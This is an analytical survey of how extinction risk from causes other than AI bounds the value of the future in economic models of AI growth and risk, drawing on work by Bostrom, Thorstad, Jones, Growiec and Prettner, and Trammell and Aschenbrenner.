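# Extinction risk from causes other than AI, and how it limits the value of the future in models of AI growth and risk

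## What the background hazard is and how it is expressed

An asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war might cause human extinction, and many researchers think that advanced AI might too. A small literature in economics and philosophy weighs the danger from AI against its main benefit, much faster economic growth. The models compare a future with advanced AI to one without it, so they include an assumption about how long humanity would last if nobody ever built advanced AI. The shorter that time is, the less humanity has to lose if AI causes its extinction.

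The background hazard is the chance per year that some cause other than AI ends humanity. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a world without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would still face other threats to its survival, and he expects these to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Estimates of the hazard differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because the people making them are not all measuring the same event.

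### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Much of the literature is about existential catastrophe, a broader concept than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why philosophers broadened it, starting with two problems with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Second, if *Homo sapiens* gave way to a successor just as intelligent and just as capable of happiness, the end of the species need not be a loss.

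Even after these repairs, the definition excludes some outcomes that seem about as bad as extinction but leave people alive. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. An existential catastrophe is therefore extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

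A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. It becomes an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. A war that killed half the world's people and set industry back two centuries would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if industry later recovered.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents one of the more detailed models of growth under AI risk ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity). It sets welfare to zero from the moment humanity dies. This is right for extinction but wrong for a collapse with survivors, because their consumption would fall, perhaps terribly, but not stop.

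In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. This well-known figure includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but it is easily misread as the risk of extinction alone. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* quotes him as estimating "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years", which sounds like extinction. Growiec and Prettner report one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which narrows the outcome and shortens the period by about twenty years without changing the number. They also note that AI accounts for about ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points, so a modeller who used one in six as the background hazard would count AI twice, once in the background and once as the AI risk being studied.

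### From a probability per century to a rate per year

The hazard rate, m, is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a rate of 0.1%, humanity enters each year it reaches with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of not leaving it. The chance of getting through two years is 0.999 × 0.999, and through t years it is 0.999 multiplied by itself t times. If time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, this becomes:

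survival probability after t years = e^(−mt)

At a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years.

Adding up these survival probabilities over all future time gives humanity's expected horizon, the average number of years it has left. For a constant hazard m, the sum is 1/m, so a hazard of 0.1% a year gives an expected horizon of 1,000 years. At that rate, humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within the first 693 years, but the average is higher because there is a small chance of surviving for several thousand. The expected horizon also stays the same as time passes if the hazard is constant, so people alive after 1,000 years could expect another 1,000.

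Some evidence supports the assumption of a constant rate for natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil evidence that a constant risk fits the extinctions of many groups of species fairly well. No such record exists for human-made dangers, which could rise or fall within decades. The survival formula still works if the hazard changes, as long as m is the average hazard over the period.

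Experts mostly state their judgements as a probability per century, P. To turn one into a yearly rate, set the chance of surviving the century, 1 − P, equal to e^(−100m) and solve for m:

m = −ln(1 − P) / 100

For one in six, this gives −ln(5/6)/100 = 0.0018, or about 0.18% a year, and an expected horizon of about 550 years. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is a little low because a hazard of that size adds up to only 15.4% over the century. For probabilities below about one in a hundred, the error from this shortcut is negligible. Using the wrong period causes a larger error. If one in six described the eighty years from 2020 to 2100, the rate would be 0.23% a year and the horizon about 440 years.

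The table below gives five reference rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived the three lowest from how long humans have already survived. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed 0.1% a year, and the highest rate is Ord's one in six.

| Rate as quoted | Yearly rate | Chance per century | Expected horizon | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
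| 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.00011% | 0.011% | 870,000 years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: likely ceiling on natural causes, from 2 million years of the genus *Homo* |
| 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.0011% | 0.11% | 87,000 years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: likely ceiling on natural causes, from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* |
| 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.0071% | 0.71% | 14,000 years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: near-certain ceiling on natural causes, from the same 200,000 years |
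| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years | Stern Review: a modelling assumption |
| 1 in 6 per century | 0.18% | 16.7% | about 550 years | Ord: a judgement about existential catastrophe from all causes, AI included |

A modeller needs the rate of extinction from every cause except AI, and no row in the table gives exactly that. The figures from the survival record are upper bounds on the hazard, so the horizons beside them are minimums, but they cover only natural dangers, not nuclear or biological warfare. Ord's figure includes both kinds of warfare, but it also includes AI and outcomes with survivors. The true background hazard could lie almost anywhere in the table's range, or below it.

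Lowercase *m* is the extinction hazard in this report and in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but in Bostrom's paper it is the yearly chance that an individual dies.

### Time preference, curvature and tolerable AI risk

A hazard rate supports a judgement about AI only when a model combines it with assumptions about how much future welfare matters and how much extra wealth improves welfare.

Time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model discounts welfare merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1%, welfare a hundred years from now counts for 37% as much as the same amount today. Bostrom distinguishes time preference from ordinary prudence. Someone who wants good things early because he may not live to enjoy them later is reasoning about risk, and a model that already has a separate term for risk should not also include that risk in ρ.

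Mathematically, the extinction hazard m has the same effect as the rate of time preference ρ. The model multiplies welfare t years ahead by e^(−ρt) because it comes later and by e^(−mt) to account for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, so the effective discount rate is ρ + m. With a time preference of 1% a year, welfare a century away counts for 37% of its present value, and adding a hazard of 0.18% a year lowers this to 31%. It is therefore easy to count extinction risk twice, since a discount rate may already reflect people's fear of extinction, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge.

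Curvature, θ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When θ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are, and utility has no upper limit. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). If θ = 2 and consumption is measured in multiples of bare subsistence, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units of welfare, going from 100 to 200 adds 0.005, and the total can never exceed 1. People who are already rich on this scale would therefore gain little from an AI boom but lose nearly everything in an extinction.

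The tolerable AI risk is the probability of AI-caused extinction at which a model's planner is indifferent between building advanced AI and not building it. Suppose the future is worth 80 without AI, 100 with successful AI, and 0 if AI kills everyone. A 20% risk lowers the expected value of building AI to 80, so the tolerable risk is 20%. More generally, the tolerable risk equals one minus the ratio of the value without AI to the value with successful AI.

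The tolerable risk depends heavily on the curvature of utility, θ. With a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, Growiec and Prettner find a tolerable risk of 45% at θ = 1 and 0.28% at θ = 1.5. (The paper's results table gives the second figure as a probability, 0.0028; a sentence in the text misprints it as "0.0028%".) Both values of θ are well within the range of economists' estimates, though most estimates are above 1.

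### Existing people or all future people

Models also differ in whose welfare they count, and this greatly changes the role of the background hazard. An evaluation is person-affecting if it considers only the interests of people who already exist, and impersonal if it also considers everyone who might exist later.

Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built successfully, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97% (one minus 40/1,400). Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so this threshold applies only to the lifespans of existing people and cannot settle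 how much risk humanity as a whole should take.

The two views diverge so far because individuals die and are replaced. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work this out for a model with no time preference. A purely selfish person discounts the future at the sum of the yearly chance of their own death and the yearly chance of extinction, and has no reason to care which comes first. A dynasty, meaning a family line that values its later members as much as its present ones, can replace members who die. If births keep its size constant, it discounts at the extinction hazard alone.

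A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5% annual risk of death. Adding a background hazard of 0.18% a year shortens the selfish person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 37. The dynasty is limited only by the background hazard, so its horizon is about 550 years.

The background hazard matters a good deal in models of existing people, because successful AI might bring them very long lives. If AI cured ageing but left the other causes of extinction as they were, a background hazard of 0.18% a year would cut life expectancy from Bostrom's 1,400 years to about 390. A hazard is called unaffected if it stays the same whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and removable if successful AI would eliminate it. Bostrom counts the chance of reducing removable hazards among the benefits of superintelligence.

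If the population grows, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare gives more weight to later generations because they are larger. Growiec and Prettner show that the expected total is finite only if the extinction hazard exceeds the population growth rate. With population growth of 0.5% a year and a hazard of 0.18%, the total would be infinite unless the model also included some time preference. A planner who considers only average welfare in each period avoids this problem and discounts at the hazard rate, regardless of population size.

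Estimates of m cannot resolve the ethical dispute over whether to count future people at all. Greaves observes that premature extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that the implications of person-affecting views are much less clear. The choice also affects who would gamble on deploying AGI. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

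## How a constant hazard limits the value of the future

If every year of human existence has the same value and the background hazard, m, never changes, the future is worth its expected length, 1/m years, however long the Earth stays habitable. At a hazard of one in six per century, humanity has less than a 1% chance of reaching the year 5000, so the far future adds almost nothing to the expected value, even though humanity could in principle last a billion years.

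If building advanced AI carries a one-off probability x of killing everyone, the expected loss is x times the value of the future:

expected loss = x/m years

A 10% risk of extinction from AI shortens humanity's expected future by about 8,700 years if the background hazard is one in 87,000 a year, and by about 55 years if it is one in six per century. The loss is about 160 times smaller at the higher hazard because humanity's expected future is already that much shorter. The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the background hazard. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, so it gives the expected loss from taking the risk but doesn't settle how much AI risk a planner should tolerate.

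Time preference shrinks the difference, because the future is then worth 1/(ρ + m) years instead of 1/m.

| Time preference | Value of the future at 1 in 87,000 a year | Value of the future at 1 in 6 per century | Cost of a 10% AI risk at the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87,000 years | 549 years | 8,700 and 55 years |
| 0.1% a year | 989 years | 354 years | 99 and 35 years |
| 1% a year | 99.9 years | 84.6 years | 10.0 and 8.5 years |
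| 3% a year | 33.3 years | 31.4 years | 3.3 and 3.1 years |

At a 3% discount rate, the future would be worth 33.3 years with no extinction hazard, and the highest hazard rate in the table lowers that by less than two years. The dispute over m therefore matters little to anyone who discounts at 3%, but it matters a great deal to planners who give future generations nearly the same weight as the present one.

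### Why persistent risk makes prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the more danger humanity is in, the less valuable it often is to reduce that danger. He is arguing against people who believe both that existential risk this century is very high (he uses 20% as an example) and that reducing it has astronomical value.

He starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v, each carries the same probability r of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it:

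value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. These values are the 1/m cap counted in centuries, but slightly lower because a century that ends in extinction counts for nothing.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. Its value is fv, whatever the level of risk. For example, halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points. Surviving the century brings that century plus an expected four more, so the gain is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. Halving a 2% risk removes only one percentage point, but survival would then bring an expected fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century.

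A cut measured in percentage points is worth fv/r, so a higher total risk weakens the case for prevention. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the total risk is 0.2% and half a year if it is 20%. This version applies to the AI gamble, because the chance that AI kills everyone is an absolute probability that humanity adds to its other risks. The formula is the same as x/m with the sign reversed.

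Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who claim risk is high in order to show that prevention is important may be weakening their own case. He calls this a "dialectical flip". A version of the paper appeared in *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. They assumed that the programme would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. If biological threats carry a 2% chance of extinction per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad keeps these figures but sets the total risk from all causes at 20% per century. The cost then rises to $50, because a humanity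 saved from biological extinction is likely to die of something else fairly soon. If the programme lowers the risk in the present century only, the cost is $250, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

The same correction lowers estimates of how many people will live in the future. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill multiplied ten billion lives per century by 10,000 centuries to get a hundred trillion future lives on Earth. Thorstad calculates that with a 20% risk per century, the expected number is 40 billion.

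These results assume that every century has the same value. Economic growth raises the value of the future, but it also makes that value more sensitive to the hazard. Thorstad finds that if the value of a century grows linearly, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century at r = 20% and 50 times at r = 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at the higher risk and about 50,000 times at the lower. The ratio between the optimist's and the pessimist's figures thus rises from 100 to about 11,000, so a good estimate of m matters more in a model with rapid growth, at least if the planner is patient.

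A shrinking population would have the opposite effect. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Even with no extinction risk, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. That is two or three centuries of lives at ten billion a century, a tighter limit than a hazard of one in six per century imposes. Thorstad acknowledges that projections of fertility over many centuries are very uncertain, but it is also an assumption that the population stays constant.

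### The time of perils

Most people who think extinction risk is high today do not expect it to stay high for ever. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation that gains the power to destroy itself enters a dangerous period, in which it either dies or learns to control that power. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, humanity is in such a period now, and the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives it.

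Thorstad accepts that this could restore the enormous value of prevention. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r, and that a safe future afterwards is worth V. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) V

The term in v is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed the value of one century. Nearly all the possible gain comes from the term in V, which is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of reaching it. That term shrinks exponentially as the dangerous period gets longer. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, with r at 20%.

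| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(A sentence in the preprint gives 160 centuries for a two-century period followed by a risk of 0.1%. The formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

So the danger has to pass quickly, and what follows has to be very safe. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving, since a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

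Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass in this way. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but technology will keep advancing, so their own reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by learning to act as one. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would raise their stake in preventing extinction by a factor of twenty at most, far less than the hypothesis needs. Settling other planets would not help much in the next few centuries either. It would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century, and a group capable of killing everyone on Earth with an engineered pathogen could probably spread it to Mars too.

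In a footnote, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other threats. In the terms used here, the background hazard would then be removable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasises this possibility. It gives a 5 or 10% probability that a benign superintelligence, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When challenged in the comments, the author calls this a subjective judgement. But a 5% chance of facing only natural causes of extinction, at a risk of one in 87,000 a year, would by itself contribute about 4,350 expected years. That is roughly eight times the whole expected future under a constant risk of one in six per century.

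### A hazard that depends on technology and safety spending

Economists have a more specific reason to expect the danger to pass. Some believe pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air and water, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. In a 2020 draft, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to extinction risk. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety.

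Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he raises several objections. Consumption drives the risk in the 2020 model, whereas pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pandemics, which come from technology. Moving workers into safety also does not always reduce risk. Only a deflection system would remove the danger from a large asteroid, and Ord thinks that researching one would be unwise because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumed that society spends the optimal amount on safety, but safety is a global public good, and each country would rather that others paid for it.

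Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and believe that the new version withstands the criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which grows at a constant rate, and δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The planner chooses x, the fraction of potential consumption that people enjoy (elsewhere in this section, x is the AI risk). People give up the rest for safety, for example through bans on dangerous production methods or spending on pandemic detection. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to A and x, respectively.

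Early on, people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to trade consumption for safety. Humanity can escape man-made catastrophe forever only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. Whether it does depends on the curvature of utility, θ (γ in the paper's notation). If θ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a real chance of lasting until some natural cause ends it. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If θ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant positive level. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both of these last two cases.

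In their simulation, θ is 1.5, time preference and technological growth are both 2% a year, and today's hazard is 0.1% a year, taken from the Stern Review. The hazard starts to fall after about 25 more years, and the chance of avoiding man-made catastrophe for good is about 65%. If the hazard stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be zero and the expected horizon would be 1,000 years. A 65% chance of facing only natural causes, at one in 87,000 a year, adds up to an expected horizon of about 57,000 years. For a planner with no time preference, a 10% AI risk would therefore remove about 5,700 expected years if the hazard falls this way, but 100 if it stays constant. Planners who agree on today's hazard but not on whether it will fall can thus differ more than fiftyfold in their estimates of the loss from AI risk.

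The 65% is only illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked some of the parameters so that the hazard would turn down at a convenient point on their graph. The new model answers the complaint that technology, not consumption, drives the risk. Thorstad's doubt about whether money can buy safety still applies, because the result requires β to be greater than α. That condition means society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If society can't do this, only a fall in consumption to zero prevents catastrophe. The model also still has a planner who chooses the optimal policy, but no actual government coordinates safety spending for the whole world.

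Their main conclusion is that faster technological progress can improve the chance of survival. If some existing technology is already dangerous, a world that stops advancing faces the same risk every year until a catastrophe happens. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage and makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

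They treat the risk that comes from the act of developing a technology separately, calling it transition risk, and find that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on whether humanity survives it. The danger from AI is at least partly transition risk. If an AI system delivered the ten-year leap but had more than about a 1.1% chance of killing everyone, it would lower humanity's chance of survival. On this model, reaching safety a decade sooner cannot justify an AI risk of several percent.

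### Averaging over uncertain rates

Even if the hazard is constant, uncertainty about its rate raises the cap on the value of the future. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one in 87,000 a year or one in six per century. The planner cares about the expected length of the future, which is the average of the two horizons, 87,000 and 549 years, or about 43,800 years. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.092% a year and a horizon of about 1,090 years, which is too short by a factor of 40.

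Over 10,000 years, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving at the low rate and almost none at the high one. The two rates are equally likely, so the overall chance of survival is about 45%. Using the average rate wrongly gives a chance of about one in 9,600, because it replaces an even chance of very little danger with the certainty of a medium-sized one.

The low rate also becomes more credible as time passes without an extinction. After 1,000 years of survival, the probability that the low rate is correct rises from 50% to 86%, and the expected hazard for the next year falls from 0.092% to 0.027%. The world has not become safer, but for someone planning today, this fall in expected hazard affects the value of the future much as a time of perils would.

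*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this reasoning to the Stern Review. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the mean horizon is 5,500 years. A constant rate of about 0.018% would give the same horizon, and that rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. A constant yearly hazard also exaggerates the risk from dangers that may not exist at all. If nobody can build superintelligence, for instance, humanity does not face that risk anew each year.

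The mean horizon now comes mostly from the low rates, which answers Thorstad but is also a weakness. A planner who is 99% sure the risk is one in six per century and gives a 1% chance to one in 87,000 per year has a mean horizon of about 1,410 years, and more than 60% of it comes from the 1% chance of the lower rate. Nobody can justify such a small probability with much precision. Adding a slight chance of an even lower rate would raise the horizon again, so the answer depends largely on how low a rate the planner is willing to consider.

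The AI risk and the background hazard may also be linked. A world whose governments handle nuclear and biological weapons badly might well handle AI badly too. Suppose the AI risk is 15% if the background hazard is high and 5% if it is low, an average of 10%. The expected loss is then about 2,200 years, half of what a planner would get by multiplying 10% by the mean horizon of 43,800 years. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the number of catastrophes and the number of lives at stake separately and multiplied them, although risky futures contain fewer lives.

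This makes little difference to an impatient planner. At a time preference of 3%, the future is worth about 32 years whether one averages the rates or the values.

### Impatience and the incentive to prevent extinction

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging extinction risk can weaken the will to prevent it. Nobody can observe the extinction hazard, so the discount rate depends on what people believe the hazard is. If they start to think extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, however much they care about their descendants. Any investment that pays off in the distant future then looks worse to them, including investment in preventing extinction. Investing less in prevention raises the risk, which makes people even more impatient.

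Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a measure will work and so can lower their estimate of the risk as they approve it. This may cover most real cases, because hardly anyone would fund a safety measure that they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates but do not model how much to spend on prevention, which depends on how much of the hazard the measure removes. If it removes the whole hazard, a greater danger gives more reason to act. With a time preference of 1%, abolishing a hazard of one in six per century adds about 15 years to the value of the future, while abolishing one of one in 87,000 a year adds about a tenth of a year. The paradox holds for a measure that removes one small threat and leaves the others in place. Removing a hazard of 0.001% a year is worth about 28% less against the higher of those two background hazards than against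 the lower.

The effect on impatience is also small at any plausible hazard. Growiec and Prettner report that people in experiments discount the future at about 33% a year on average, and macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. Adding 0.18 percentage points to the 5% rate shortens the valued future from 20 years to 19.3. Their mechanism may contribute to humanity's neglect of extinction risk, but ordinary impatience explains far more of it.

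How much it is worth paying to avert one threat also depends on the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. Society pays for all these policies out of the same consumption, so each one it adopts makes the next harder to afford. Judging them one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal, according to their 2014 working paper. Their results do not carry over directly to extinction because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, this line of research deals with catastrophes equivalent to a proportional cut in consumption, which people survive.

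Averting one extinction threat makes it more valuable to avert the next. If two man-made threats each carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, on top of a natural hazard of one in 87,000 a year, the horizon is about 500 years. Removing either threat alone extends it to about 990 years, while removing both extends it to 87,000 years. A planner who assessed each threat separately, taking the other as given, would see two gains of about 490 years and miss almost all of the benefit of removing both.

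## What models of AI growth and risk assume about other causes of extinction

Economists included extinction risk in their discount rates well before they modelled AI. The Stern Review argued that the possibility of extinction was the only good reason to give later generations' welfare less weight. It therefore set the rate of time preference equal to its assumed extinction risk, 0.1% a year.

Most models of AI growth and risk could also include a background hazard in the discount rate, but the modellers chose their rates for other reasons. Without AI, the world in these models usually grows steadily richer forever, with no chance that anything else wipes humanity out.

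### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, presents two models of the choice between growth and survival. In the first, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant for ever. The planner maximises the expected welfare of a population of fixed size, and should keep the AI running as long as:

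value of a year of life < yearly growth / yearly AI risk

The left side is in multiples of a year's consumption. Americans' lives are typically valued at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. That is about six times average annual consumption. The right side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

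With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out along the way. With θ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the AI risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5 and the planner never turns the AI on. The results depend heavily on these two risk figures, which Jones calls "completely made up".

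Jones includes no extinction risk from causes other than AI in this model, and adding a constant one would not change the result. Extinction deprives people of the rest of their future, and growth makes that same future richer, so shortening the expected future reduces the loss from extinction and the gain from growth in equal proportion. Time preference cancels out for the same reason.

This depends on the growth and the risk both arriving immediately. The economist Tom Houlden drops that assumption in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). He spreads the risk over the years the AI runs and lets the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. With near-logarithmic utility, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, because people would become richer even without the AI. Houlden also notes that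 the discount rate can represent extinction risk from sources other than AI.

Houlden then asks whether a pause for safety research is worthwhile. He considers a six-month pause that lowers an AI risk of 1% a year by a twentieth or a tenth. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% or lowers it by around 0.4%. In August 2025 he added a correction to another table, which gives the best length of pause, because his code had found local optima instead of global ones. After fixing the error, he found more cases in which some pause is best. His original conclusion, that a pause is worthwhile only if safety progress is fast and either the discount rate is low or utility is weakly curved, may therefore be too strict.

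Humanity still faces other dangers during a pause. Houlden's discount rate can include the risk from those dangers, but it stays the same after AI arrives. His model therefore leaves out one of the main drawbacks of a pause if AI would reduce that risk, which is that the reduction would come later.

### Individual deaths as a stand-in for extinction

Jones's second model is a single choice between adopting AI and doing without it. Adoption carries a one-off risk of extinction, followed by faster growth if humanity survives. The planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive at each date, and population changes with births and deaths:

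effective discount rate = time preference − birth rate + death rate

In Jones's main calibration, the death rate, *m*, is 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Like Bostrom's *m*, it is not the extinction hazard. Time preference minus the birth rate is also 1% a year, so the effective discount rate is 2%. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and humanity never dies out.

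The table gives the AI risk that Jones's planner will tolerate if AI raises growth to 10% a year.

| Curvature (θ) | AI leaves the death rate at 1% | AI halves the death rate to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When utility has a ceiling, longer lives raise the tolerable risk far more than extra wealth does. At θ = 2, infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9% to 7.1%, whereas halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change the chance of being alive, and only their sum affects the result.

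A background extinction hazard would enter the formula exactly as the death rate does, so halving the death rate is equivalent to AI removing a background hazard of 0.5% a year. That hazard would give a 39% chance of extinction per century, and it is nearly three times the yearly rate implied by a one-in-six chance per century. Jones's figures show that the tolerable AI risk can be much higher when AI removes another hazard, but 0.5% a year is more than almost anyone proposes for causes other than AI.

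The equivalence matters most when the planner is patient. Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate to −0.45%, which makes the effective discount rate 0.55% without AI and 0.05% if AI halves the death rate. The future is worth about 180 years of welfare at 0.55% and 2,000 years at 0.05%. If AI also makes consumption infinite, the planner accepts an AI risk of 91% at θ = 2. Without the fall in mortality, the same planner accepts only 3.1%. The 91% figure is sensitive to other extinction risks, because a background hazard of 0.18% that AI did not remove would more than quadruple the 0.05% discount rate.

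Jones also admits that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people regard extinction as worse. He holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that this faster growth isn't essential, he describes a world where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to reach it. But the planner must still value a doubled population twice as much, which people with other views about population would dispute.

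### Spending on AI safety

In a later draft, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much income society should give up to make it safer. In the model, a representative person weighs consumption now against the chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of their life. The baseline excludes benefits to future generations.

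In that baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety in each of the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. These shares are large because the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption, so it is worth giving up a lot of consumption to avoid even half a percentage point of risk.

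Jones says here that other extinction risks could be included in the discount factor, which is 0.99 a year, and would make little difference if they are small. His reasoning is sound for deciding how much to spend. Adding a one-in-six risk of extinction per century would lower the weight on welfare after the first decade by only about 1.8%.

Other risks may nevertheless be about as large as the AI risk in Jones's baseline. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe per century, with AI accounting for ten percentage points. That leaves about seven points for everything else, or roughly 0.07% a year. Over ten years, this is a 0.7% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with the 1% chance of extinction that Jones assigns to AI. Anyone who accepted both figures would have reason to spend heavily on the other risks too, and Jones notes that his framework could apply to them.

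### Growiec and Prettner's world without AI

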